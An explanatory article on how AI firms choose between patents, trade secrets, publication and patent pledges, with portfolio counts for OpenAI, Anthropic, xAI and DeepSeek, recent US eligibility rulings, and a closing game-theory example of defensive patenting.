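# Patents, trade secrets, defensive publication and patent pledges, and how they affect the spread of AI capabilities

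## What can a firm do with a new AI technique, and how does each choice affect its spread?

A firm that finds a better way to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a new method of training a neural network, can patent the method, keep it secret, publish it, or patent it and promise not to sue people who use it. The choice affects diffusion, the spread of a technique or capability from its first developer to others. AI firms seldom make the same choice for everything. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the large developers combined patents, trade secrets and open-source licences.

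A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that grants it, for about 20 years from filing, in return for a public description of the invention. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder keeps it secret. Defensive publication means publishing an invention so that nobody can patent it afterwards. A patent pledge is a public promise by a patent owner not to enforce some or all of its patents, usually with conditions.

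A firm's choices differ in whether others can learn the technique and whether they are allowed to use it. A patent discloses how the technique works but lets the firm stop others from using it. A firm that keeps the technique secret tells nobody how it works, but cannot stop a rival who discovers it independently from using it.

| Choice | Can others learn the technique? | May others use it? |
|---|---|---|
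| Patent | Yes, usually 18 months after filing | Only with a licence, in countries where the patent is in force, until it expires |
| Trade secret | Not from the firm; only through their own research or by studying the product | Yes, if they found it by lawful means |
| Publication | Yes, at once | Yes, unless a patent covers it |
| Patent with a pledge | Yes, as with any patent | Yes, while they keep to the pledge's conditions |

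A rival that knows a technique and is allowed to use it may still need time, computing power and skilled staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea takes effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even after giving the idea away. Firms can lengthen that monopoly by patenting an invention and keeping secret the know-how that makes it work well.

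### How a patent works

A patent application contains a description, which must explain the invention clearly enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It also contains claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not do. Readers can therefore learn methods from the description that the claims don't stop them from using. Suppose a patent on a training method describes how to choose data, what order to present it in and a formula for adjusting the learning rate, but claims only the formula. Readers may copy the other two steps unless another patent covers them. They may also look for a design-around, a different method that reaches the same result without infringing the claims.

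A patent applicant must show that the invention is new and not obvious. The patent office tests novelty against the prior art, which is everything public before the filing date. The US patent office (USPTO) counts conference talks, websites and YouTube videos. An invention that differs from the prior art can still fail if the difference would be obvious to a person with ordinary skill, and the USPTO gives a mere change of size as an example. By that standard, a firm would be unlikely to get a patent on a known neural network just for making it larger. Even after a patent is granted, a challenger who finds an earlier publication can ask a court to cancel it. Many countries also refuse patents on mathematical methods and computer programs as such, and US courts exclude abstract ideas, so it is doubtful whether some AI inventions can be patented at all.

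A firm's own paper can count as prior art against its patent application. In countries with a rule of absolute novelty, a lab that posts a paper cannot obtain a valid patent by filing the next day. Some countries allow a grace period, usually of six to twelve months. Under the US novelty rule (govinfo, *Title 35—Patents § 102*), an inventor's own disclosure does not defeat an application filed within one year. Neither does another person's disclosure of the same material, if the inventor had already made it public. A lab that wants both a paper and patents in the absolute-novelty countries has to file before it publishes, though one day before is enough. In the United States, it can secure a filing date with a provisional application, which needs no claims and gives the lab 12 months to file the full version.

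Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing date, often before deciding whether to grant them. The United States makes an exception for applicants who certify that they have not filed and will not file in any country with 18-month publication. They can ask for confidentiality under the rules in the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*. The public then sees the invention only if the patent is granted, but the applicants give up patents in most of the rest of the world.

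A patent's 20-year term runs from the filing date, so time spent in examination shortens the period in which the owner can stop others from using the invention. US law extends the term for certain delays at the patent office, and a patent lapses early if its owner stops paying maintenance fees.

Each patent covers one country or, in some cases, a region. The Patent Cooperation Treaty has 159 member states, according to WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026), and lets a firm start the process in many of them with one application. Each national or regional office still makes its own decision, so there is no world patent. The resulting group of filings for one invention is called a patent family. Calvin and Leung note that an owner cannot use one country's patent to sue over infringement in another, although the document still counts as prior art there. A patent can therefore spread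 knowledge of a technique to countries where the owner cannot stop others from using it. For example, an engineer in Paris can read a US patent and, if the owner has no patent in France, use the method there.

Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 154*, a US patent on a process includes the right to stop others from importing products made abroad by that process or selling them in the United States. The statute does not mention trained AI models, so a court would have to decide whether a file of model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, is such a product.

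Two further limits apply to the "may use" column of the table. A patent lets its owner exclude others but, as the USPTO stresses, does not give the owner the right to practise the invention. A lab with a patent on an improvement may still need a licence for the older method it builds on, and a lab that publishes its work cannot promise readers that nobody else's patent covers it. Whether academic researchers may use a patented technique also depends on where they work. Calvin and Leung report that the European Union has a research exemption and the United States has none, so a US university could in principle be sued for infringement.

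### How a trade secret works

Trade secret protection needs no application and has no fixed end. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be protected by reasonable steps such as confidentiality agreements and access controls. The protection is narrower than a patent's. The holder can act against theft, breach of contract and other dishonest ways of obtaining or using the information but, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets, cannot stop anyone who reaches the same result through independent research or reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions). The WIPO guide to trade secrets contrasts this with patents, which are infringed even by someone who reinvents the method independently.

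Much of the knowledge in an AI lab is in its employees' heads, which makes secrecy harder. In many countries an engineer who changes jobs may use the general skill and experience gained at the old firm but may not hand over its secrets. A new employer that knows it is receiving another firm's secret, or is grossly negligent in not knowing, is also liable. The line between general skill and a secret is often unclear, and some knowledge of a method is likely to move with the people who developed it.

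### One method, four sets of dates

Suppose a US lab completes a new training method on 1 January 2027 and acts on its choice the same day. Suppose also that patent offices take three years to grant a patent.

If the lab applies for patents in the United States and several other countries, and publishes nothing itself, rivals learn the method around 1 July 2028, when the offices publish the application. No patent exists yet, so rivals may start using the method. In the United States, though, the lab can later collect a reasonable royalty for a rival's use before the grant if it notified the rival of the published application and then obtained a substantially identical claim. From 1 January 2030, when the patents issue, until 1 January 2047, rivals need a licence in every country where the lab holds a patent, even if they worked out the method alone in September 2027. Where the lab holds no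 patent, rivals may use the method from July 2028 indefinitely.

The firm could change these dates by filing differently. If it applied only in the United States and asked for the application to be kept confidential, rivals would first read about the method in January 2030, and those outside the United States could use it in their own countries from that day. If it filed a provisional application on 1 January 2027 and the full application a year later, the method would still be published in July 2028, but the US patent would last until 1 January 2048.

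A trade secret has no fixed end date. If a rival independently discovers the method on 1 January 2028, it may use it that day without permission or payment, and it has the same four choices as the first lab. If the rival files for a patent at once, the first lab's secret will end around 1 July 2029, when the application is published. The first lab may also need a licence for something it invented a year before the rival, except where national law lets earlier users carry on. If nobody rediscovers or leaks the method, the lab can keep its advantage beyond 2047, when a patent would have expired.

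If the lab posts a full paper on 1 January 2027, rivals learn the method that day and may use it immediately, unless someone else's existing patent covers it. Nobody who files later can validly patent what the paper discloses, except the lab itself in countries that allow a grace period. In the United States, the lab has until 1 January 2028 to file, and an application filed that day would normally become public around 1 July 2029. Unless the lab commits not to file, US rivals therefore cannot be sure for two and a half years that it hasn't applied for a patent on the method.

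Finally, suppose the lab files on 1 January 2027, as in the first case, and pledges not to enforce the patents when the application becomes public in July 2028. Rivals learn the method then and may use it, subject to the pledge's conditions. A common condition is defensive termination, which ends the permission for anyone who sues the patent owner. The lab could also post a paper and the pledge on 2 January 2027. Rivals would then have the method almost as early as with plain publication, and the lab would keep a patent to use against anyone who broke the terms.

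### Why the speed of spread matters

It is disputed whether rivals should have the method in January 2027, in July 2028 or much later, and Bostrom sets out considerations on both sides. Algorithms cost little to share, so faster spread brings economic benefits to more people sooner, reduces duplicated research and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the gains from advanced AI. Outside researchers can also examine the methods for safety problems. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, goes further and rates the near-term social dangers of proprietary systems well above those of misused open ones, in remarks collected by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The case for slower spread rests mainly on competition between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's margin shrinks, and it cannot easily stop to make a system safe. Bostrom imagines a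 control mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A lab with rivals three months behind would lose its lead by building it. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a US government analysis, adds the concern that freely available model weights could help rival states get around American restrictions on computing hardware. Bostrom acknowledges that the case for slower spread is weaker for work done long before AI becomes dangerous, because that work will probably have spread by then even if the lab keeps it secret. The case also assumes that the leader would spend its extra months on safety, and neither a patent nor a trade secret obliges it to.

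## What have AI companies patented, published and kept secret?

In the 2010s the large technology companies filed many AI patents and published much of their AI research. The firms behind the best-known AI models of the 2020s have filed far fewer patents, and since 2023 some of them have also stopped describing how they train their models. Trade secrets leave no public record, so an outsider can only infer that a firm is keeping a method secret, usually because its products depend on the method and the firm has neither patented nor published it.

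### Large portfolios and open research in the 2010s

In February 2020, Calvin and Leung described the older pattern, in which companies patented their AI work and also shared it. Microsoft held more US machine-learning patents than any other company between 2000 and 2015, but it also released source code for machine-learning methods and, in some circumstances, licensed its patents free of charge. Amazon, Google, IBM, Facebook (now Meta), Baidu and Tencent also held many AI patents, released substantial parts of their systems as open source and presented their work at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Google both published and patented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models.

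In 2014 Google, Amazon and Facebook signed a brief asking the US Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to obtain, calling them "a plague on computer-related industries". Calvin and Leung point out that this category includes a considerable share of the more theoretical AI patents. The companies kept filing for patents, largely so that they could countersue anyone who sued them. Asked about Google's new AI filings in 2018, spokespeople for Google and its research lab DeepMind said that they "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". This statement did not give anyone a licence. Google had more than 50,000 active patents across all its businesses, and Calvin and Leung estimate that a portfolio of that size can cost tens of millions of dollars to maintain.

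Apple was late to share its research openly. Its secrecy had made it hard to recruit leading machine-learning researchers, who expected to publish. In 2017 it started a machine-learning journal and let its staff present findings at the main conferences. Firms that specialised in national-security work or hardware kept more of their work secret. Calvin and Leung did not investigate trade secrets directly because information about them is hard to get, so their account covers patents and open-source releases more fully than what the same companies withheld.

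### How publication narrowed

OpenAI at first published its main ideas and filed no patents. It published reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. It also published its research on scaling, which measured how predictably a language model improves as its developer adds parameters, data and computing power. The patent-analysis firm PatentVest found no OpenAI patent on either (*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, 2026). Both are now prior art against patent applications, including OpenAI's own.

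The change is easiest to see in OpenAI's papers. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training text. The technical report released with GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The report described the model's test scores and risks at length but did not explain how to build a similar model.

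Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its AI labs, has also become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the lab was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and that researchers were finding it harder to get approval to publish. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so even a delayed paper can reach rivals well before a patent on the same method would.

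Other developers continued to describe their models in detail. In July 2024 Meta published a paper on the architecture, computing power and training stages of its Llama 3 models, and let people download the weights. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did the same with its V3 model in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1 and explained the reinforcement learning that had taught the model to reason step by step. A rival could learn most of the method from these papers but would have to assemble its own data, because neither company released its training data.

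### OpenAI's patents

By July 2026, according to PatentVest, OpenAI owned 69 patents and applications. Its own staff had filed 49 of them, the earliest in mid-2022. Another 16 came from Rain Neuromorphics, a chip start-up, and four from Rockset, a database company. PatentVest dates both purchases to 2024. Some of the purchased patents go back to 2018, so counting them as OpenAI's own work would make it appear to have been patenting hardware and databases years before its first filing.

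PatentVest describes the 69 items in OpenAI's portfolio as patent families, but it counts the US, international and European versions of one invention separately, when they belong to a single family. OpenAI bought 20 of the items and filed the other 49 itself. The document numbers show that those 49 are 26 granted US patents, 15 published US applications, seven international applications and one European application. PatentVest estimates that all 69 items cover 34 to 36 distinct inventions, but that estimate fits only the 49, which fall into roughly three dozen groups by subject. The 20 bought patents cover other inventions. OpenAI itself had therefore sought patents on about three dozen inventions that were public by July 2026.

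| Subject of OpenAI's own filings | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving models to users and developers | 7 | Reusing a model's earlier work when a prompt repeats the same text |
| Images and video | 6 | Generating video from small blocks that span both space and time (Sora) |
| Chat interface | 6 | Rewriting only the sentence that a user selects (Canvas) |
| Training, speech and content filters | 6 | Recognising speech in many languages with one model (Whisper) |
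| Writing and running code | 5 | Running several candidate programs and keeping the one that passes most tests |
| Operating a computer | 4 | Learning to click and type from videos of screens |
| Memory and personalisation | 4 | Learning which facts about a user are worth keeping |
| Groups of agents and scheduled tasks | 4 | Coordinating agents through a shared log |
| Connecting to outside services | 3 | Reading a description file on a company's website to learn how to call its service |
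| Text editing | 3 | Inserting a passage that fits the text on both sides |
| Chip packaging | 1 | Relaying signals to memory that sits far from the processor |

Most of these inventions are features that users can see, and OpenAI filed patent applications on several of them just before launch. It filed on Canvas, its tool for editing documents alongside the chatbot, three days before releasing it. Its video filings have a first filing date of 14 February 2024, the day before it announced Sora. Some of the claims are surprisingly specific, such as the automatic 50% discount in the patent on reusing repeated text, which was also on OpenAI's price list.

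PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. It states that none of the patents covers model architecture, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, usually on huge amounts of text) or alignment (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend). This fairly describes OpenAI's main language models, since the list contains no patent on the design of a GPT model, its general pretraining or reinforcement learning from human feedback. But it is too broad a claim about the whole portfolio. One patent covers contrastive pre-training, a way of teaching a model to represent text and code as numbers so that related items end up close together. Another filing describes distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a slower, more elaborate system. The Sora filings describe a network design for video. Other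 filings cover a filter for sexual, violent or hateful content, a tool that removes personal information, and an automatic check that custom chatbots follow OpenAI's policies.

Some of the filings also explain training methods in enough detail to be useful to rivals. In April 2023 OpenAI filed for a patent on training a model to operate a computer. Such a model needs many examples of a screen paired with the click or keystroke that changed it, and paying people to label thousands of hours of video would cost far too much. In the method OpenAI describes, people label a modest amount of video, and a first model learns from it to identify the action taken at each moment, using the frames before and after. That model then labels a large quantity of ordinary internet video. A second model trains on those labels using only the earlier frames, because later frames don't exist yet when it is in live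 use. PatentVest estimates that OpenAI filed about two years before companies began racing to patent computer-using agents.

The filings on code describe a similar way of producing training data without human labels. A model writes several programs for the same task, and the system runs each one against automated tests. It then uses the results to select the best program and as new training data. PatentVest's list includes international and European versions of the code invention but only a US patent for the computer-use method. If the list is complete, developers in Europe or China can use the computer-use method without OpenAI's permission.

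PatentVest read mainly the descriptions in the patents and did not analyse the claims closely, so its report is better evidence of what OpenAI has disclosed than of what OpenAI can stop others from doing. Some claims may also be weak. PatentVest notes that OpenAI asserts savings in computing power in many of the filings without supporting measurements, and that it has to distinguish some filings from its own earlier publications.

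PatentVest also looked at citations between patents. OpenAI's filings cite Microsoft's patents about 96 times, IBM's 76 and Google's 70. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance are among the ten companies that cite OpenAI most often. PatentVest takes this as evidence that Chinese labs are reading OpenAI's patents, but the evidence is weak because patent examiners add many citations. The citations do show that the two Chinese companies are seeking patents on related technology.

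As of July 2026, PatentVest had found no case in which OpenAI sued anyone for patent infringement, though it checked the public record only lightly. OpenAI has publicly promised to use its patents only defensively. PatentVest speculates that this could change once OpenAI goes public and has investors who expect it to earn money from all its assets, but nothing in OpenAI's conduct so far supports that.

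### Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has filed far fewer patent applications than OpenAI and bought most of the patents it owns. *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by the patent-services firm Lumenci, counted 61 patents and applications in 18 families as of 23 September 2025. Anthropic had acquired 60 of them and originated one. Twenty-three were US filings, nine were Chinese, and the rest were in the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, Australia, South Korea and the international patent system. Lumenci found no lawsuits over any of them.

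In a later count, in July 2026, PatentVest found about 17 patent families in Anthropic's portfolio. The database it used links 16 of them to IBM. Lumenci classes the patents as acquired, but PatentVest suggests checking the US patent office's ownership records to confirm that IBM sold them rather than licensing them. Either way, the patents contain very little information about how Anthropic builds Claude. Lumenci sorts them into networking, software and computer systems. Their first filing dates run from 2016 to 2021, and most of the inventions predate Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

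Anthropic has one patent on an invention it developed itself, an agent that operates software by looking at the screen. The company filed for it on 20 March 2024, launched the feature in October 2024 and received the US patent on 12 August 2025. Like most of OpenAI's filings, it protects something that customers can see. Anthropic has no patent of its own on the architecture or training of its language models, so whatever it has not published about them remains secret, though it may have filed applications that are still confidential.

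xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, had no AI patents or applications in a July 2026 survey by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and described its approach to intellectual property in SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator in June before selling shares to the public. SpaceX refers there to its "selectively patented inventions and technologies" and says that it relies on patents, trade secrets, copyright and contracts. It lists expertise in AI development as part of its proprietary knowledge, and it generally has employees sign confidentiality agreements and agreements that assign their inventions to the company. Trade secret protection depends on such precautions. However, the same few paragraphs cover rockets, satellites and AI and give no patent numbers for any of them. The patent applications that SpaceX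 mentions may all concern its older businesses.

IFI CLAIMS found no DeepSeek patents in any country, but a search under DeepSeek's own name would miss any patent registered to its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, or to another affiliate. If the finding is right, neither DeepSeek nor xAI has patents, but DeepSeek, unlike xAI, has chosen to publish its methods in detail.

### Patent counts for 2025, and what they leave out

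The older technology companies still file far more AI patent applications than the specialist labs. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counts AI patent applications by company for 2025, and IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* adds worldwide figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from the same survey.

| Company | US AI applications, 2025 | Worldwide AI applications, 2025 |
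|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| Microsoft | 585 | Not stated |
| Huawei | Not stated | 1,822 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 4 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Google filed about 25 times as many US applications as OpenAI and nearly 100 times as many as Anthropic. The comparison exaggerates differences in the firms' willingness to patent, since Google and Samsung have many more products that can use AI. US counts are also a poor measure of Chinese companies' patenting. Alibaba, which develops the widely used Qwen models, filed four US applications, but that count leaves out any it filed in China.

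Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. US grants were about 7% below their 2023 level, although patents on generative AI were still increasing. Applications for patents on AI agents grew fastest, rising 40% in the United States in a year. Nvidia filed the most of these, with 128 US applications, followed by Microsoft with 112 and Google with 91. The only patent Anthropic has filed on technology it developed in-house also covers agents.

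Patent filings are a poor guide to the research priorities of companies that rely on secrecy, though Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) presents filings as an indication of where companies direct their research. Lily Iacurci, a marketing manager at IFI CLAIMS, said that some firms hold only a few defensive patents and others lean more on trade secrets. That is a plausible explanation for the low patent counts, but it is impossible to tell from the counts which unpatented methods a firm has kept secret and which it has published or never had.

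The counts are also out of date because patent applications are usually published 18 months after they are first filed. When IFI CLAIMS and PatentVest reported in July 2026, most applications first filed after January 2025 were still confidential. As of December 2026, most applications first filed after early June 2025 are still confidential. If Anthropic first filed an application on 26 October 2026, the date of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application would normally become public in late April 2028.

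This delay affects what "2025" means in the table. IFI CLAIMS does not say whether it counted applications filed in 2025 or published in 2025. It probably counted by publication date, because the survey found strong growth. A count by filing date should have shown a steep drop, since patent offices had not yet published most of that year's applications. If so, the figures mostly describe inventions that companies first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. OpenAI's 27 applications would then date largely from the year or so after GPT-4, and the table would contain almost nothing about what these firms decided to patent in 2025.

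The same reasoning helps explain a mismatch in Anthropic's figures. If its seven US applications became public in 2025, PatentVest should have been able to see them in July 2026, yet it found only one invention that originated at Anthropic. Most of the seven are probably applications in the families that came from IBM, or further versions of the one computer-use patent. OpenAI's figures also differ between sources. PatentVest lists 12 US applications with 2025 publication numbers, three of them from Rain, while IFI CLAIMS counted 27. Part of the gap probably comes from applications that have since become patents, which PatentVest lists under their new numbers.

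Some inventions become public less than 18 months after filing because the patent office grants the patent before then. Anthropic's patent on its computer-use agent issued less than 17 months after filing. Of OpenAI's 26 granted US patents, 16 have the code that the US office uses for patents whose applications it never published. Confidential US-only applications may never become public if the office refuses them. The public part of a recent portfolio can therefore include a few new inventions that the office examined quickly but leave out many older ones.

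The absence of a patent is therefore better evidence that a company didn't apply for one when the method is older. OpenAI published its work on scaling and human feedback years ago, and any patent application from that period should be public by now. Nobody outside the companies can yet know whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI applied in 2026 for patents on the training methods behind their current models.

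## Why do AI firms keep core methods secret rather than patent them?

AI firms rarely explain why they leave a training method unpatented, so outsiders infer the reasons from the firms' filings and from what patent lawyers write. The explanation that best fits the filings is that a firm can seldom tell whether a rival is using its training method. Lawyers write more about whether AI methods are eligible for US patents, but eligibility has become less of an obstacle since 2025, at least for the methods that labs most want to protect.

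### Detecting a copied method

A patent owner has to find out who is infringing before it can sue or ask for a royalty. This is easy for a product feature. If a rival's chatbot rewrites only the sentence that a user selects, OpenAI can open the product and see the resemblance to Canvas. But OpenAI can't tell from a chatbot's answers how the developer ordered the training data, set the learning rate, or scored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Similar test scores are also poor evidence of copying, because two labs can reach them by different methods. *New Eyes on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, suggests that the difficulty of detecting infringement may matter as much as the legal rules on what is patentable.

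A patent on a training method can therefore help rivals more than it protects the lab. Rivals can learn the method from the published application and use it in private with little risk of a lawsuit. If the lab keeps the method secret, it can't sue rivals who develop it independently, but this is a small loss by comparison because the lab would seldom have learned of their use anyway.

Some methods are easier to detect. Meta and DeepSeek publish papers on how they train their models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can work out most of its architecture. In a lawsuit, a US court can order the defendant to hand over internal records, though the patent owner needs a plausible case to get that far. The difficulty of detecting infringement therefore explains secrecy about training better than it explains the lack of patents on architectures. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI patented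 a method of teaching a model to operate a computer from videos of screens, since a rival could use that method without being noticed.

### Whether the law allows the patent

US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and a training method consists largely of mathematics. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court set a two-step test. A court first asks whether the claim is essentially about an abstract idea. If so, it looks for an "inventive concept", something in the claim that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself.

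The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive had sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes to show in which areas. The court held the patents invalid because they only applied established machine learning to a new kind of data, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports. Recentive's system kept retraining itself, but the court regarded repeated training as inherent in machine learning, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit*. The ruling is limited because Recentive had not claimed any specific way of improving the machine learning itself, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*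 (2025) explains. A lab that invents a better training method can make such a claim.

In September 2025 the US patent office considered a DeepMind patent application for a remedy for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it is trained on a new one. The method estimates how important each parameter is to the first task, then trains the network on the second task with a penalty, based on those estimates, that protects its performance on the first. A board of the patent office had rejected the claims as obvious and, on its own initiative, as abstract.

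In *Ex parte Desjardins*, the office's director, Squires (2025), set aside the finding that DeepMind's claims were too abstract to be eligible for a patent. He accepted that the main claim contained a mathematical calculation but found that the claim as a whole improved how the model worked, because the model could learn new tasks while keeping old ones and developers could store one model instead of several. He also warned that refusing patents on AI as a category would endanger American leadership in AI. The panel left the finding of obviousness in place, so DeepMind still had no patent.

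The US patent office made the *Desjardins* decision a precedent in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), by deputy commissioner for patents Charles Kim, added it to the manual that examiners follow. Examiners may no longer dismiss parts of a claim as "generic computer components" without considering whether they improve the technology. Applicants must still describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it, and claim a particular way of achieving it rather than the result. ILN IP Insider's *The Recent Expansion of Patent Elegibility for AI Inventions Before the USPTO* (2025) describes a later case, *Ex parte Mittal*, in which a board relied on *Desjardins* to accept a method of retraining a model already in use.

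However, the patent office cannot bind the courts, so a patent that examiners grant under *Desjardins* can still fail in court. The Supreme Court declined to review *Recentive* on 8 December 2025, and in May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026) still advised companies to check their claims against that ruling.

It is unclear how often that would happen. The Bloomberg Law article, by the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen, reports that most concluded AI patent suits ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a finding that the patent was invalid, but that patent owners won at least in part in most cases before the patent office's board. Cohen infers that eligibility is a bigger problem for these patents than prior art, presumably because the board mostly reviews granted patents against prior art, while courts consider both. The evidence is thin, since a settlement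 doesn't show which argument worried the owner. Many of the patents also covered uses of AI, such as detecting vaping or analysing heart scans, which are more vulnerable to an eligibility challenge under *Recentive* than a new training method would be. For a lab with a specific improvement in training, the eligibility rules add legal costs and uncertainty but do not rule out a patent.

The European Patent Office's guidelines treat neural networks and training algorithms as mathematical methods, which European law excludes from patents only "as such". A claim that involves a computer avoids this exclusion, but the office then ignores any feature without a technical effect when it decides whether the invention is obvious. Mathematics counts if it serves a technical purpose, such as detecting irregular heartbeats, or if its design takes account of how the computer works internally. Using machine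 learning in a new technical field can support a patent in Europe, whereas it carries little weight in the United States under *Recentive*. A better general recipe for training a language model may be harder to patent in Europe, because the office does not regard classifying text by its content as technical in itself.

### Earlier papers and the wait for a grant

Years of open papers, such as OpenAI's on scaling and human feedback, have also left little that a patent could claim broadly. A lab can usually still claim something narrow, such as one formula for weighting training examples, but rivals can design around a narrow claim more easily.

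Prior art only partly explains the secrecy. It also limits patents on interface features, and OpenAI files those anyway. It should matter less for recent work, because a method that a rival has kept secret generally doesn't count as prior art. But a lab takes a risk if it waits to see whether a method is worth patenting. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a firm cannot patent a secret process if it began selling products made by that process more than a year before filing. If courts treat paid access to a trained model the same way, a lab will lose the right to a US patent on its training method unless it files within a year of first selling access.

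Another common explanation is the time it takes to get a patent. Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the process often outlasts the commercial life of the technology. DeepMind's application on catastrophic forgetting has a US filing date of January 2019, and the patent office was still deciding appeals on it six years and eight months later. That case is extreme, and Anthropic's patent on its computer-use agent took less than 17 months.

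Training methods can change faster than patents are granted. If a lab had applied for a patent on its training recipe when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the grant had taken three years, the lab could not have sued anyone until March 2026. That is more than a year after DeepSeek's R1 paper showed rivals how to add a long stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The transformer, by contrast, dates from 2017 and is still in use, and a patent granted after three years has 17 left to run. The wait is therefore a good reason not to patent a recipe that will be obsolete in two years, but a poor reason not to patent a lasting architecture. Interface features also change quickly, so the wait does little to explain why firms patent them but not training methods.

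### Methods that AI finds

Most patent offices require a human inventor. A team led by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, tested the rule by filing applications around the world that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) reports that the US, UK and European patent offices refused them. South Africa accepted one, and an Australian appeal court overturned an early success there.

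The current US guidance on inventions made with AI dates from November 2025 (Hopfinger, Kenton and colleagues, 2025, *AI IP Year in Review*). Under the 2024 guidance it replaced, the patent office asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies its ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

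Suppose an engineer asks a model for a cheaper training schedule, and after thousands of experiments it returns one that cuts the cost by a tenth. The engineer had a goal in mind but not the schedule. Google has argued for a generous reading of the law in such cases. Its head of patent policy, Laura Sheridan (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan* that people can be inventors if they design the AI system for a specific purpose or recognise that its output is inventive. Her example was MnasNet, a Google program that searches for neural network designs suited to phones. It produced an image-recognition network that mixed two sizes of filter, where earlier mobile designs had used one. In Google's view, the engineers who saw the value of that design could patent it. It is doubtful that seeing the value of a finished design counts as conceiving it under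 the 2025 guidance.

A lab cannot validly patent a method that no person conceived, but it can still keep the method secret, because trade secret law does not require an inventor. This difference explains little about the methods of the early 2020s, most of which people devised, but it will matter more as models do more of the research, and it pushes the labs that automate most towards secrecy. Labs can limit the problem by recording who had which idea, a practice Google urged the patent office to encourage.

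### Researchers and reputation

Patents can also put off the people a lab wants to hire. Calvin and Leung report that some AI researchers object on principle to patents on broad methods, which they regard as mathematical truths rather than inventions. Software developers can be just as hostile. Facebook tried to add a term to the licence for React, its popular free software for building web pages, that would have ended the licence of any user who sued Facebook over patents. It dropped the plan after developers protested.

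Researchers' dislike of patents is a weak reason for secrecy, because researchers tend to dislike secrecy too, as Apple found before 2017. A firm that cared mainly about its reputation with researchers would publish its methods. Concern for reputation may explain why AI firms have been slow to sue, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have become more secretive even though this probably makes recruiting harder.

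### Why firms still file

Firms with no plans to sue still want patents so they can countersue if sued. Suzanne Michel, then senior patent counsel at Google, called the result "mutually assured destruction" at a 2013 symposium that Calvin and Leung quote. A simple game with made-up payoffs shows how it works.

Two firms sell similar AI products, and each decides whether to build a patent portfolio at a cost of 2. A firm with a portfolio can sue the other. The defendant then pays the firm that sued 10, and each side pays 2 in legal fees. If only firm A has patents, it sues and ends with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, while firm B loses 10 + 2 = 12. If both have patents, a suit provokes a countersuit. The two awards cancel, each firm pays legal fees twice, and both end with −2 − 4 = −6. So neither sues, and each loses only the 2 it spent on its portfolio. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

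| | B files | B does not file |
|---|---|---|
| **A files** | −2, −2 | 6, −12 |
| **A does not file** | −12, 6 | 0, 0 |

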